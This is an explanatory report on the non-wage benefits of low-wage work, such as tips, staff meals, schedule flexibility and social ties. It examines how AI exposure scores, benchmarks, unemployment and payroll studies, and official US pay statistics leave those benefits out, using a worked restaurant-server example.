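# Informal and non-wage benefits of work in measures of AI's economic impact

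## What a job provides besides its wage, and how AI can remove it

A non-wage benefit is anything of value that a worker gets from a job beyond the wage the employer pays. Examples include tips, staff meals, health insurance, paid leave, a schedule that fits around a child's school day, and the people one gets to know at work. Fringe benefits are the formal ones, which the employer provides and pays for. Informal benefits come from custom or a manager's goodwill. They are not written into contracts and often are not recorded at all.

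Economists who estimate the effect of artificial intelligence (AI) on work mostly measure the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or already does (its exposure score), the number of jobs, wages, and output. Those figures can all be correct and still leave out the non-wage benefits a worker loses. Well-paid workers also get substantial benefits, but much of that is insurance and pension contributions, which employers record in their accounts. A server's tips and free dinners are less well recorded, and they are large relative to a small paycheck. The polling company Gallup made a related complaint about job statistics in 2025, when it reported that 62% of US employees lack a high-quality work schedule. It said the usual data track jobs gained and lost but leave out much of what working in them is like.

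### Four groups of benefits

Non-wage benefits fall into four groups, based on where they come from and what form they take: money from people other than the employer; pay in kind; fringe benefits and working conditions; and social and psychological benefits. Any group can include informal benefits.

Money from people other than the employer is mostly tips, which servers, bartenders, hotel housekeepers and delivery drivers all receive. US federal law lets employers pay tipped workers a much lower wage than others, and the Dallas Observer gives $2.13 an hour as the standard serving wage. A server paid that rate depends almost entirely on tips, so a machine that changes how customers order and pay can affect the server's income even if the wage stays the same.

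Pay in kind is pay in goods or services, such as a meal before a shift, unsold bread at closing time, an employee discount, or a room for a live-in caretaker. Its value is mostly the money workers save by not having to buy these things themselves. Some of it is part of the terms of the job, while some is allowed by a particular manager and ends when that manager leaves.

Low-wage workers have less access to the familiar fringe benefits, but one of these, tuition assistance, has been growing. The Shift Project, run by researchers at Harvard and the University of California, Berkeley, surveys hourly workers at large service companies. Its September 2026 report by Henri Jackson and Kristen Harknett, *Earning and Learning in the U.S. Service Sector*, describes an expansion of tuition programs at large retail and food companies, which a tax rule encourages by exempting up to $5,250 a year. Working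 conditions belong with fringe benefits because workers trade them against pay in much the same way. They include the schedule, the physical effort, how much say workers have, and how supervisors behave. For the lowest-paid workers, informal arrangements can matter more than formal ones. *Navigating Precarity* (Hamilton, deCamara and Roll, 2026) draws on interviews with four clients of a financial-coaching nonprofit. One was working from home on the day of the interview because her infant daughter's asthma had flared up and the child could not go to daycare. Another picked up extra hours whenever a colleague was absent. Neither arrangement was based on a formal policy. Four interviews cannot show how common such arrangements are, but they do show that an assessor should ask about them.

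Social and psychological benefits include a coworker who will lend money or mind a child, a reference, a first line on a résumé, routine, companionship and status. The social psychologist Marie Jahoda called the last three latent functions of work. Treatment at work could belong to either this group or the previous one. In *Power and Dignity in the Low-Wage Labor Market*, Dube, Naidu and Reich (2022) ran survey experiments with Walmart workers and found them willing to give up an economically significant amount of pay for "dignity at work".

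Job-quality researchers group the benefits of work differently. The American Job Quality Study, a survey of more than 18,000 workers, uses five dimensions, which the Upjohn Institute's *Beyond the paycheck* (2026) lists as compensation and job security, work structure and autonomy, work environment, agency and voice, and growth and development. These dimensions help in judging whether a job is good but are less useful for working out what a particular worker has lost. They put pay, benefits and security under one heading, yet an assessor has to measure a tip, a free meal and an insurance plan in three different ways. The study's emphasis on voice is still useful, and this report covers voice under working conditions.

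### Harms in the same ledger

Low-wage jobs also harm the people who hold them, and an account of the benefits should include those harms. *Unpredictable and Unstable* (Bruey, Soto and colleagues, 2026) draws on Shift Project surveys of fast-food workers in Los Angeles County from 2021 to 2025. In the month before they answered, 27% of the workers had a shift cancelled, 40% had at least one on-call shift, keeping the time free without knowing whether they would work, and 70% had a shift's timing or length changed at the last minute. More than a quarter got less than a week's notice of their schedule. On average, they worked 13 more hours in the busiest week of the month than in the slowest. Almost half had no input into when they worked, and 68% wanted more hours than they usually got.

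Jobs can also harm workers' health. The Shift Project (2025) reported that almost two-thirds of indoor food-service and retail workers overheat on the job, many of them to the point of headaches, fatigue or nausea. In June 2026 Shift Project researchers linked points-based attendance systems, in which absences count against a worker, to people working while ill, even where the law gave them paid sick leave.

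The social benefits of work also vary between jobs, even in service work, where contact with coworkers and customers should help people form ties. Woods, Harknett and Schneider surveyed 37,615 hourly workers for *The Double Bind of Precarious Work* (2026) and found that those with more unstable schedules felt they had less support to call on from coworkers, friends and family. This is an association, and having less support may also lead to worse schedules. Still, an assessor should be wary of assuming that everyone who loses a restaurant job also loses friends or support.

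When a worker loses a job, its harms, such as cancelled shifts and a hot kitchen, end too. Leaving them out of an assessment overstates the worker's loss, just as leaving out tips and meals understates it. It is harder to say how much of the harm to attribute to the job itself, because employers can change some of it. Since April 2023, a Los Angeles city ordinance has required large retailers to give 14 days' notice of schedules and to pay extra for late changes. Bruey and colleagues compared retail workers in the city with those elsewhere in California, before and after the ordinance took effect. It cut the share working on-call shifts by 22 percentage points, and the share working "clopenings", a closing shift followed by an opening one, by 32 points. The ordinance does not cover fast-food workers, who got none of these improvements. The figures come from the Shift Project, which samples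 large companies, so they may not apply to a family restaurant where the owner writes the schedule.

### Four routes

The most obvious way for AI to take away these benefits is to eliminate the job, which removes all four groups at once, along with the harms. Many people expect this to happen in drive-through ordering. Hong (2026), in *Fast-food execs keep pushing for more AI systems*, reported that Wendy's has used AI to take orders since 2023 and that McDonald's introduced its own system in 2026. McDonald's says that it does not mean the system to replace jobs, according to Good Morning America's *McDonald's testing new AI ordering technology at some drive-thrus* (2026). The sociologist Jerry Jacobs told Hong that people too readily assume a worker is no longer needed once a computer can do the task, when an employer could instead move the order-taker to greeting customers and sorting out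 problems. Customers' preference for human order-takers may slow the change, but it would not hold employers back for very long. Hong cites research by the advisory firm Metrigy in which about 80% preferred a human, though preference for AI agents rose by more than four percentage points between the first and second quarters of 2026.

AI can also remove a job before anyone holds it. *Spring restaurant turns to AI host to stay afloat* (Dance, 2026) describes Wok & Karahi, a family-run restaurant in Spring, Texas, that brought in an AI host after a server walked out. If the owners would otherwise have hired a replacement, somebody missed out on a job, but that person will not appear in any layoff count and probably does not know it. New entrants to the workforce have the most to lose in this way. According to the Shift Project, over half of employed teenagers, and a third of US workers in their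 early 20s, hold hourly jobs in retail and food service. When an opening disappears, they lose a chance to earn a wage, get a first reference and develop the habit of turning up. Most service workers in the same survey, of about 5,300 adults, regarded their current job as a career, so students working temporarily are not the only people affected.

On the third route, the worker keeps the job but the job changes, and payroll data may not show it. An ordering tablet can reduce tips if customers tip less when no one has come to the table. An automated scheduling system can take over the rota from the manager who used to approve swaps. Monitoring changes what a shift feels like. Durbin (2026), in *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets*, reported a trial in 500 US restaurants of Patty, a voice assistant that can register when employees say "welcome", "please" and "thank you" and pass this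 on to managers. Burger King said that Patty is a coaching tool and that the company is not scoring individuals. Patty also tells employees how to make menu items, which a new hire might appreciate.

In a national survey by Equitable Growth (2024), a research organization in Washington, most US workers reported some electronic monitoring, and many reported automated assignment of tasks or schedules. Such surveys capture only what workers are aware of. Equitable Growth (2026) found that unionized workers were 82% more likely to report automated scheduling and task assignment, but it could not tell whether they experienced more of it or were better informed because of their contracts.

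The change need not be for the worse. At Thattu, a Keralan restaurant in Chicago, guests order and pay through a QR code, which is not AI but alters the server's job in a similar way. The menu price includes the tip, and servers can make $23 to $24 an hour, one owner says in Axios' *Chicago fine dining restaurants try out server-free ordering* (2024). He credits the system with keeping every member of staff for a year. The Dallas Observer describes a bar with a smaller crew than usual that pays $14 an hour where the custom is $2.13 plus tips, though whether its staff come out ahead depends on the tips they gave up. *A people-first vision for the future of work* (Friedler, Booth and colleagues, 2026) compares two cases of workplace software. Utility workers complained of a program that sends them on inefficient routes down unsafe streets, while hotel room attendants have an app, designed with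 their union's help, for reporting missing supplies. The paper attributes much of the decline in job quality to weaker unions and weaker enforcement, which began decades before modern AI. An assessor who finds worse schedules after an AI system arrives should therefore check whether schedules were already getting worse.

Some evidence appears to point the other way. Jobs for the Future's *The American Job Quality Study* (2026) found that 52% of employees who use AI at least weekly have quality jobs, compared with 32% of those who never use it. The gap probably has more to do with who uses AI than with what AI does to a job. An office worker who drafts letters with a chatbot is in a different position from a cook whose headset detects the words "thank you".

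The last route is crowding. People whom AI displaces elsewhere look for work in shops, kitchens and warehouses, so the people already there face more competition. This can hurt a restaurant's staff even if the restaurant doesn't use AI. Where a legal minimum holds up the wage, employers can instead offer fewer hours, give shorter notice of shifts, and be less accommodating when a worker's child is sick. This is a deduction from supply and demand, not an observed effect of AI, but the Los Angeles figures make it plausible. Fast-food chains there have had to pay at least $20 an hour since 2024 and have reported trouble finding staff, yet schedules remained unstable. Employers who concede so little on schedules when applicants are scarce have even less reason to concede when applicants are plentiful. Crowding is also the hardest route to trace, since the workers it hurts may never have had any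 contact with an AI system.

### A restaurant server, before and after

A hypothetical US restaurant server works 1,500 hours a year in 250 six-hour shifts. The employer pays $12 an hour and tips add $8 an hour. The server also gets one staff meal per shift and can swap shifts with colleagues. In version A, the restaurant installs AI ordering and tips fall by a quarter. In version B, the server loses the job, spends six months without work, and then takes a shop job at $17 an hour, also for 1,500 hours a year, with no tips, no meals and no say over hours.

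| | Before | Version A: AI ordering | Version B: shop job, after six months without work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer's wage, per hour | $12 | $12 | $17 |
| Tips, per hour | $8 | $6 | none |
| Cash from a full year's work, before tax | $30,000 | $27,000 | $25,500 |
| Staff meals in a full year | 250 | 250 | none |
| Say over hours | can swap shifts | can swap shifts | none |

The server takes in $3,000 a year less in version A. In version B, the server loses $15,000 in wages and tips during a half-year gap in work, before any unemployment benefit, and then takes in $4,500 a year less than before. These figures leave out the lost meals and shift swaps. Data on the employer's wage alone would show no change in version A and, once the server is back at work, a 42% raise in version B. The example is simplified. A real restaurant might raise the base wage, as Thattu did, or cut shifts along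 with the tips, and a real server might be glad to stop working late nights.

### What the employer pays and what the worker gets

A benefit such as the meals or the swaps can cost the employer far more or less than it is worth to the worker, so any estimate has to specify which of the two it measures. Famulari and Manser (1989), in *Employer-provided benefits*, call the worth to the worker the cash-equivalent value, which is roughly the least money a person would accept in place of the benefit. Marginal Revolution's *Some Simple Economics of Mandated Benefits* (2009) gives an example in which health insurance costs the employer 60 and is worth 40 to the worker. The difference of 20 acts like a tax on employing that person. Gruber (1994) explains that if the worker valued the insurance at its full cost, wages would fall by that amount and there would be no such waste. A worker who loses the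 job in this example loses insurance worth 40 to them, even though the employer's accounts show 60.

A benefit can be worth more or less to the worker than it costs the employer. One person Hamilton and colleagues interviewed called her company's health plan "really dope" but had not enrolled, because Medicaid, the public insurance program for people on low incomes, cost her less. The plan was worth something to her as a fallback, but much less than a premium. The server's shift swaps cost the restaurant next to nothing but could be what makes the job possible for someone with a small child. The staff meal has a cost in ingredients, a price on the menu and a value to the server that depends on what the server would otherwise have eaten. When the restaurant in version B cuts the job, it saves the cost of these benefits and the server loses their value, so an assessor comparing the restaurant's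 gain with the server's loss needs both numbers.

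## What the main measures of AI's economic impact count

The published measures of AI's economic impact do not cover the server's side of that comparison. They leave out non-wage benefits at different steps, and the step affects how hard the gap is to fix. Some gaps could be closed by asking employers one more question, while others come from how a measure defines work.

### Exposure scores

The best-known exposure score comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), released within weeks of GPT-4. The paper took its tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Human raters and GPT-4 judged whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without a loss of quality. A task scores 1 if the model alone could do that, 0.5 if it would need extra software built around the model, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score, called β,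 is the average over its tasks, with core tasks counting twice as much as supplementary ones. The average occupation scored 0.30 by the human ratings.

The result depends heavily on which software is counted. In a later version of *GPTs are GPTs*, the share of jobs with more than half their tasks affected is 1.8% for models with simple interfaces and just over 46% when current and likely software is included. The ratings describe what models could do in early 2023, and they now serve mainly as inputs to newer measures.

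The O\*NET task lists do not include non-wage benefits, because they describe what a worker does for an employer or a customer. Taking an order is a task, but receiving a tip, eating a staff meal and swapping a shift are not, so even a perfect rating of the tasks would miss them. The quality test also leaves out the worker. It counts quality as equal if the recipient of the output would not notice or care that a language model had helped. Eloundou and colleagues also doubted whether every occupation divides fully into tasks, and noted that their wage and employment data mostly cover documented employees in the formal economy.

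*Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) introduces a newer score, observed exposure, based on what people already do with AI. Both researchers work for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They count a task as covered if Eloundou and colleagues judged it feasible and it appears often enough in work-related use of Claude. A covered task counts fully if Claude does it with little human input and half if a person works on it with Claude. They then average over the occupation's tasks, weighting each by its share of working time. Suppose a hotel clerk spends 30% of the day answering emails, which Claude handles alone, and 20% planning room assignments with Claude's help. The clerk's coverage is 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 40%.

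Computer programmers score highest, at 75%. Anthropic gives 30% of workers a score of zero, including cooks, bartenders and dishwashers. A zero means that the occupation's tasks appeared too rarely in Claude's records to meet a minimum, so AI may still have affected the job. Burger King's Patty, for example, runs on OpenAI's technology, so its exchanges with kitchen staff would not enter Claude's records. A cook whose shifts an automated system now assigns would also stay at zero, because assigning shifts is not one of a cook's tasks. Each occupation gets a single score, so bartenders score the same whether or not their bars have installed ordering tablets.

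The most exposed quarter of workers earned 47% more, on average, than those with zero coverage. An assessor who uses the score to choose which occupations to examine will therefore tend to skip low-wage jobs.

### Sums weighted by wages

Economists need weights to turn exposure into a national figure, and they usually express them in money. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu 2025) uses a version of Hulten's theorem, which describes how savings in one part of an economy add up. The productivity gain is roughly the fraction of tasks AI affects multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks. If AI affected tasks that make up 5% of the economy and cut their cost by 15%, productivity would rise by 0.75%.

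In a sum like this, a benefit counts only to the extent that it costs someone something. The server's shift swaps barely register because they cost the restaurant almost nothing. When the restaurant saves money on order-taking, the saving is added as a gain, but the server's losses are not subtracted. The theorem assumes an idealized economy in which a worker who leaves one task is worth as much, and is as well off, in another. That simplification is workable for forecasting output, but it fails for anyone whose job was clearly better than their next best option, a difference economists call a job rent.

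In *The Iceberg Index*, Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) define exposure as the share of the wage value of an occupation's skills that AI systems can perform. They matched more than 13,000 AI tools to a list of over 32,000 skills and applied the result to 151 million US workers. Already visible AI adoption, mostly in computing and technology, accounts for 2.2% of wage value, or about $211 billion. The work that the tools can technically do, including administrative, financial and professional work, accounts for 11.7%, or about $1.2 trillion. They left out robots, so the index doesn't count the physical side of kitchen and cleaning work.

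Such a total weights each worker by their wage. If AI can perform a tenth of the skills of an analyst who earns $100,000, the analyst adds $10,000 to the total. The server from the earlier example, with the same exposure, adds $1,800 if the wage data include only what the employer pays, or $3,000 if they also include tips. Neither figure includes the value of the server's 250 staff meals.

Adding benefits to the weights might not raise low-wage workers' share of the total as much as one would expect. A correction that counted only fringe benefits would add the analyst's insurance and pension contribution but not the server's meals, and could leave the server with an even smaller share.

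### Benchmarks

Benchmarks test what AI models can do, and some cover work selected for its economic value. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US output. Among occupations in which at least 60% of the work was digital, they looked for the five in each sector with the largest total wages and compensation. This gave 44 occupations that together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks from their own work, and other professionals compared the models' output with a human's without knowing which was which.

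A restaurant server's work would not meet the benchmark's digital requirement, and the benchmark also leaves out manual work and tasks that involve communication between people. Those exclusions are deliberate and suit a test of office work. The dollar figure attached to each task is more likely to mislead. It is the estimated time multiplied by the occupation's median hourly wage, so a seven-hour task in a $40-an-hour occupation is valued at $280. That approximates what an employer pays in wages for the work, but it leaves out the insurance that came with the job and whatever a junior employee would have learned by doing the task.

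The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real projects that clients paid freelancers to do and measures how often the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% at launch, and Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. The price of a project probably makes up a larger share of what a freelancer gets from the work than a wage does for an employee, because freelancers get no insurance, leave or meals from an employer. The price still leaves out control over one's hours, good reviews and repeat business.

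Another way to choose test questions is to ask workers what they want AI to do. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) compared a set of older multiple-choice benchmarks with the wishes of 1,500 workers, who rated, task by task, how much they would like AI to automate the work and how much human involvement they wanted to keep. A language model labeled each benchmark question with the five work activities closest to it. Only 6% of the benchmarks' weight fell on activities where workers welcomed AI both as a replacement and as a helper, while 27% to 29% fell on activities where they wanted little or no AI.

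Their paper also contains a formula for how much a question should count, given that AI companies put effort into whatever a benchmark rewards. For a benchmark with a single question, the best weight is

w × x / (x + r × s)

where w is how much society values better performance on the question, x is how easily a company can improve it, s is how noisy the score is, and r is how much the company dislikes risk. If x is 3 and r × s is 1, the question should get three-quarters of its social value as weight. Workers' interests can enter only through w, so non-wage benefits would have to go there as well. Haupt and colleagues filled w with workers' wishes about tasks, and a wish about a task is not a wish about a job. A shift manager might be glad to let software draw up the rota, while the staff would miss being able to ask the manager for a change.

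Haupt and colleagues acknowledge that workers' preferences leave out consumers, firms, students and safety. They also considered only cognitive activities, and the benchmarks they examined are question sets, unlike GDPval's office projects, so the 6% figure should not be applied to newer tests.

### Unemployment, hiring and pay

Outcome measures track what happens to workers, regardless of what AI can do. Anthropic's economists chose unemployment as their main outcome because they think it comes closest to capturing harm, since an unemployed person wants a job and has not found one. Using the US government's monthly household survey, they compared the quarter of workers with the highest coverage to the 30% with zero coverage. The gap between the two groups' unemployment rates has barely changed since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. They estimate that they could have detected a relative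 rise of about one percentage point. McCrory later repeated the comparison on newer data and got the same result, according to 新智元's *Anthropic：AI没有导致失业率的增加* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press.

This method is poorly suited to detecting crowding. The comparison group consists of cooks, bartenders, dishwashers and others with zero coverage. If people who lose office jobs start competing for kitchen work and unemployment rises among cooks too, the gap narrows, so measured harm falls even though actual harm has grown. Massenkoff and McCrory say they would not attribute a parallel rise across all workers to AI.

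Unemployment figures also omit people who have stopped looking for work. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) added people who say they want a job but do not count as unemployed. This made the rate for recent graduates nearly two percentage points higher, but the wider measure still showed no significant increase in the summer of 2026. Researchers can widen the definition of joblessness with existing data, but measuring what the jobs provided would require new survey questions.

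The strongest sign of change is in hiring. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, summarize a revision of their paper *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which uses records from the payroll company ADP. They found no widespread job loss, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations highly exposed to AI was 19% lower in June 2026 than it would have been had it kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed occupations. The gap was 15% a year earlier, and it comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from layoffs.

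The 19% gap reflects both a fall of about 11% in this age group's employment in the more exposed occupations since November 2022 and a rise of about 10% in the less exposed ones (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81). Roughly half the gap therefore comes from growth in the comparison group. A graduate who cannot find a programming job and becomes a home health aide widens the gap twice, because the more exposed group has one fewer worker and the less exposed group has one more. The job as an aide may come with less insurance and less predictable hours, but both jobs count the same in the payroll data.

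Researchers still disagree about how much of the fall in junior employment AI caused. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive. The fall shrinks when they account for education, some of it began before generative AI was in wide use, and it is larger in their sample than in national surveys. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) reviews the conflicting studies. One found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI. A Danish study found the same age pattern but no link to whether a firm encouraged AI use, and another study attributed the fall in junior hiring to remote work. Massenkoff and McCrory found a 14% drop in the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 start jobs in exposed occupations, but the result is barely statistically significant. Some of the young people who did not start these jobs may have stayed in an existing job or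 gone back to school.

Anthropic's own hiring fits the pattern, though it is a single, unusual company. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that junior technical positions make up a smaller share of the company's hiring than before, and that by August its interactive AI agents were working six hours for each hour an employee worked.

To follow the same firms over time, the Stanford team kept only the roughly 25,000 that stayed in ADP's payroll records for all five years. The sample therefore excludes firms that opened, closed or changed payroll company in that time, which matters for small employers such as restaurants. It also excludes workers without an occupation code.

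Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that employers have adjusted employment more than base pay. Their measure of base pay excludes bonuses, equity and other variable pay, presumably including tips. Base pay could therefore hold steady while tips fall, the health plan becomes more expensive or free meals end. Economists would expect some employers to make these cuts, since lowering a stated wage is more conspicuous.

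### Surveys

Anthropic's Economic Index Survey, launched in April 2026, covers more of the non-wage side of work than any other measure here. Anthropic asked Claude users how they expected AI to affect six aspects of their work over the next year: pay, job security, the ability to find a new job, meaning, autonomy and human interaction. The last three overlap with working conditions and with what Jahoda called the latent functions of work.

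People who handed whole tasks to Claude more often were more optimistic about all six, most of all about pay and finding a new job. Anthropic could not rule out that they were enthusiasts to begin with, though the result changed little after adjusting for how long people had been using Claude. Respondents worried more about others than about themselves. One in ten thought they were likely to lose their own job, while over a third thought a junior colleague had a more than 60% chance of losing a job within a year.

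The bigger problem is the sample, which Anthropic says does not represent the general population. The results come from about 9,700 people whose answers Anthropic could link to their use of Claude, excluding anyone with fewer than five sessions. Only 12% were women, although the most exposed workers are 16 percentage points more likely to be women than those at zero coverage. About 30% worked in computing, which accounts for 4% of US jobs. Food preparation and serving workers were under-represented, and the optimism of software engineers is weak evidence about restaurant workers.

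Even with a representative sample, the six aspects would not cover insurance, leave or pay in kind, and only autonomy comes close to covering schedules. Respondents also gave only the direction of change they expected. Someone who expects AI to reduce contact with colleagues has not said whether a raise of 1% or 10% would make up for it, so an assessor cannot compare the answer with a change in pay.

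Workers can also be good judges of how far AI has reached into their jobs. When Anthropic asked workers what share of their tasks AI could do on its own, their answers were generally higher than observed exposure. This is partly because the survey reached heavy users of AI and few people do every task listed for their occupation. But respondents also know which AI products their employer has introduced, and records of Claude use don't include that information.

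### What the narrow measures are good for

These measures are reasonable for their purposes, which their creators mostly stated. Eloundou and colleagues offered exposure as a proxy for potential impact and did not distinguish between AI that helps workers and AI that replaces them. Chopra and colleagues compare their index to a map of earthquake zones, which shows where the risk is but not when an earthquake will happen. GDPval is meant to give warning before adoption shows up in economic statistics. Including the value of a lawyer's health plan would not improve a test of whether a model can draft a legal brief.

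Narrow measures also have practical advantages. Payroll data cover millions of workers every month using consistent definitions, and a similar monthly series on benefits such as staff meals seems unlikely. A broad index would need many more assumptions, and a rise in one part could hide a fall in another. Unemployment is the better measure for detecting the start of mass layoffs.

A count of lost jobs is a fair guide even to lost benefits, because workers who lose a job also lose the benefits attached to it. Suppose a restaurant chain cuts 200 order-taking jobs, each of which provided $1,500 a year in meals and unrecorded tips. The workers lose $300,000 a year on top of their wages, before subtracting the harms that end with the job or adding what the next job provides. Payroll data show how many jobs were cut, but the assessor has to find the value of the benefits separately. This method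 does not work when a job survives in a worse form. The table shows what the main measures would record for the server in the two earlier versions.

| Measure | Version A: AI ordering, tips fall by a quarter | Version B: six months without work, then a shop job |
|---|---|---|
| Observed exposure | no change | the score for shop work replaces the score for servers |
| Unemployment | no change | six months, if the server is looking for work |
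| Payroll employment | no change | one job fewer, then one more elsewhere |
| Employer's base pay | $12 an hour throughout | $12 an hour, then $17 |
| Anthropic's survey | possibly a worse answer on pay, if the server uses Claude | possibly worse answers on pay and autonomy, if the server uses Claude |

In version B, the unemployment figures cover the six-month gap, which costs the server $15,000 in wages and tips. That is more than the server loses over the next three years from lower cash pay, so the unemployment figures are a reasonable choice for an assessor who has time for only one measure. In version A, the employer's sales records are more useful than any of the published measures because they usually include tips paid by card.

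## Which benefits official pay statistics record

An AI measure that weights occupations by pay can count a benefit only if the pay data include it. The US government publishes many kinds of pay data, and they define pay differently. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) alone has 12 surveys or programs on pay and benefits, according to its *Overview of BLS Statistics on Pay and Benefits*. *A Comparison of Selected Official Wage Measures* (Weinstock 2023), a guide written for Congress, compares several official series and concludes that none is best for every purpose. For the restaurant server in the earlier example, the choice of series determines whether pay appears to rise or fall.

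### Six sources and eight benefits

Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS) is a survey of employers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics* describes it as the only comprehensive source of regularly produced pay rates by occupation, so anyone who scores occupations is likely to need it. Employer Costs for Employee Compensation (ECEC), also an employer survey, gives the average hourly cost of wages and benefits. Current Employment Statistics (CES) is the monthly payroll survey that produces the average hourly earnings figure in the jobs report.

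The Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages (QCEW) adds up the reports that employers file for state unemployment insurance. The Current Population Survey (CPS), the household survey that Anthropic's economists used for unemployment, also collects earnings from a quarter of its monthly sample. The Bureau of Economic Analysis compiles the national accounts from many sources. The accounts include total compensation as part of national income, and their wage and salary figures come mainly from the QCEW.

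In the table, "yes" means that the published figure includes the money, though it may not show it separately. "Not stated" means that the agency's definition doesn't specify whether the money is included.

| Benefit | OEWS | ECEC | QCEW | CPS weekly earnings | CES | National accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tips | yes | no | yes, in most states | yes | only tips on tax forms | yes |
| Staff meals | no | no | yes, in most states | not stated | no | yes |
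| Lodging | no | no | yes, in most states | not stated | no | yes |
| Merchandise discounts | no | not stated | not stated | not stated | not stated | not stated |
| Uniform allowance | no | no | not stated | not stated | not stated | military only |
| Overtime premium | no | yes, as a benefit | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Health insurance (employer's share) | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Paid leave | no | yes | yes | not stated | yes | yes |

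No source has a yes in every row, and merchandise discounts do not get a yes from any source.

For its occupational wage survey, the Bureau of Labor Statistics instructs employers to add tips to base pay. Its *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS) Pay Terms* also counts hazard pay, but excludes meal payments, discounts, uniform allowances, tuition repayments, perquisites, overtime, and extra pay for nights and weekends. OEWS therefore covers only some of the extra pay for worse conditions, which economists call a compensating differential. If a dishwasher loses a night premium of $1.50 an hour because scheduling software has moved the work to the daytime, OEWS will not show the pay cut.

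The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (ECEC) defines wages as regular payments from employer to employee, so it excludes tips from customers. It also excludes free or subsidized room and board, even though the employer provides it. Its benefits category is much broader than fringe benefits in the usual sense, because it includes overtime, bonuses and the employer's Social Security contributions as well as insurance and leave. An assessor who treats the total as the value of a job's fringe benefits will therefore overstate it. ECEC also averages benefit costs over all workers, including those without access to a plan. If a quarter of the workers in a group have insurance that costs $4 an hour, the published cost is $1 an hour, although most of the group get no insurance and the insured workers would lose a benefit that costs $4 an hour.

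Two sources can include the same benefit but count it differently. Suppose a worker on $12 an hour works 1,500 hours a year and gets 60 hours of paid leave, worth $720. ECEC divides that cost by hours worked, which adds 48 cents an hour to the wage. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Current Employment Statistics* counts the leave as both pay and paid hours, so average hourly earnings are $18,720 divided by 1,560 hours, or $12, and would be the same if the employer abolished paid leave.

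The Current Employment Statistics (CES) survey has changed its rule on tips. An older Bureau of Labor Statistics handbook excluded them, while employers now include tips that appear on workers' annual tax forms. An assessor who compares restaurant earnings over decades should check which rule applied in each year.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages* probably comes closest to recording what a restaurant server takes home. Under most state laws, the wages it records include tips and the cash value of meals and lodging. In Oregon, according to *Data Sources and Limitations*, they also include vacation and holiday pay. They leave out employers' health insurance contributions. Because severance pay counts, layoffs can briefly push up recorded wages.

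CPS earnings depend on memory. Weinstock explains that people report what they "usually" earn, and that interviewers who have to define the word say it means what someone earned in more than half the weeks worked in the past four or five months. If tips fell in March, the old amount could still count as "usual" in May. People paid only in kind count as wage and salary workers, but the definition of earnings names overtime, commissions and tips and does not mention a room or meals.

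The national accounts are the most complete official pay statistics. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Compensation of Employees* (2019) covers cash, pay in kind, insurance and pensions, but leaves out anything an employer must provide for the work to get done. A cook's required apron is therefore a business expense, though military uniform allowances count as pay. The agency also adjusts for unreported pay, including tips, which added $94.1 billion for 2017, about 1% of all wages and salaries. The national accounts are far less useful for studying a single job because they give totals by industry, so one figure includes the meals and wages of both servers and cooks.

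Other countries' accounts may count different payments. The international standard, the *System of National Accounts 2008*, also counts pay in cash and in kind, but recommends excluding severance pay and pay for time lost to illness or injury. The Bureau of Economic Analysis includes both because its source data do not separate them out. If an AI system replaces a cashier who then receives severance, US compensation includes that payment, but a country that strictly follows the standard would exclude it. An assessor comparing the two countries' labor costs should first adjust for this difference.

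### The same server in three sources

As before, the server earns $12 an hour plus $8 in tips and eats 250 staff meals over 1,500 hours a year. In this example, the employer reports each meal at $5, and none of the jobs comes with insurance or paid leave. The table shows the figures that three of the sources would give for the original job, the job with AI ordering (version A) and the later shop job (version B) if everyone in the relevant group were like this server.

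| Source and figure | Before | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| OEWS, hourly wage | $20 | $18 | $17 |
| ECEC, hourly wages and salaries | $12 | $12 | $17 |
| QCEW, average weekly wage | $601 | $543 | $490 |

For the shop job, OEWS shows a pay cut of 15%, the QCEW a cut of 18% and ECEC a raise of 42%. Each figure is correct by its own definition. The QCEW cut is larger than the OEWS cut because it also includes the server's lost meals. None of the three includes shift swaps.

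OEWS also overstates the annual pay of part-time workers. BLS calculates annual wages by multiplying the hourly wage by 2,080 hours, a full-time year. The server's $20 an hour becomes $41,600 a year, but the server earned $30,000 in cash. The meals that OEWS leaves out are worth only $1,250 on these assumptions, so the annual figure is still too high for this worker. An AI measure that multiplies the number of jobs by annual OEWS wages will overstate the wage bill of any occupation with many part-time workers. Multiplying the hourly wage by actual hours avoids this, and CES publishes average weekly hours by industry.

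OEWS is also slow to reflect changes, because each estimate pools six rounds of the survey over three years. If every server moved to version A at once, two of the six rounds would reflect the change a year later, and the average would be about $19.33, before any adjustment for wage growth. The table above shows only the figure once all six rounds reflect the change. Weinstock describes OEWS as less useful for comparisons over time.

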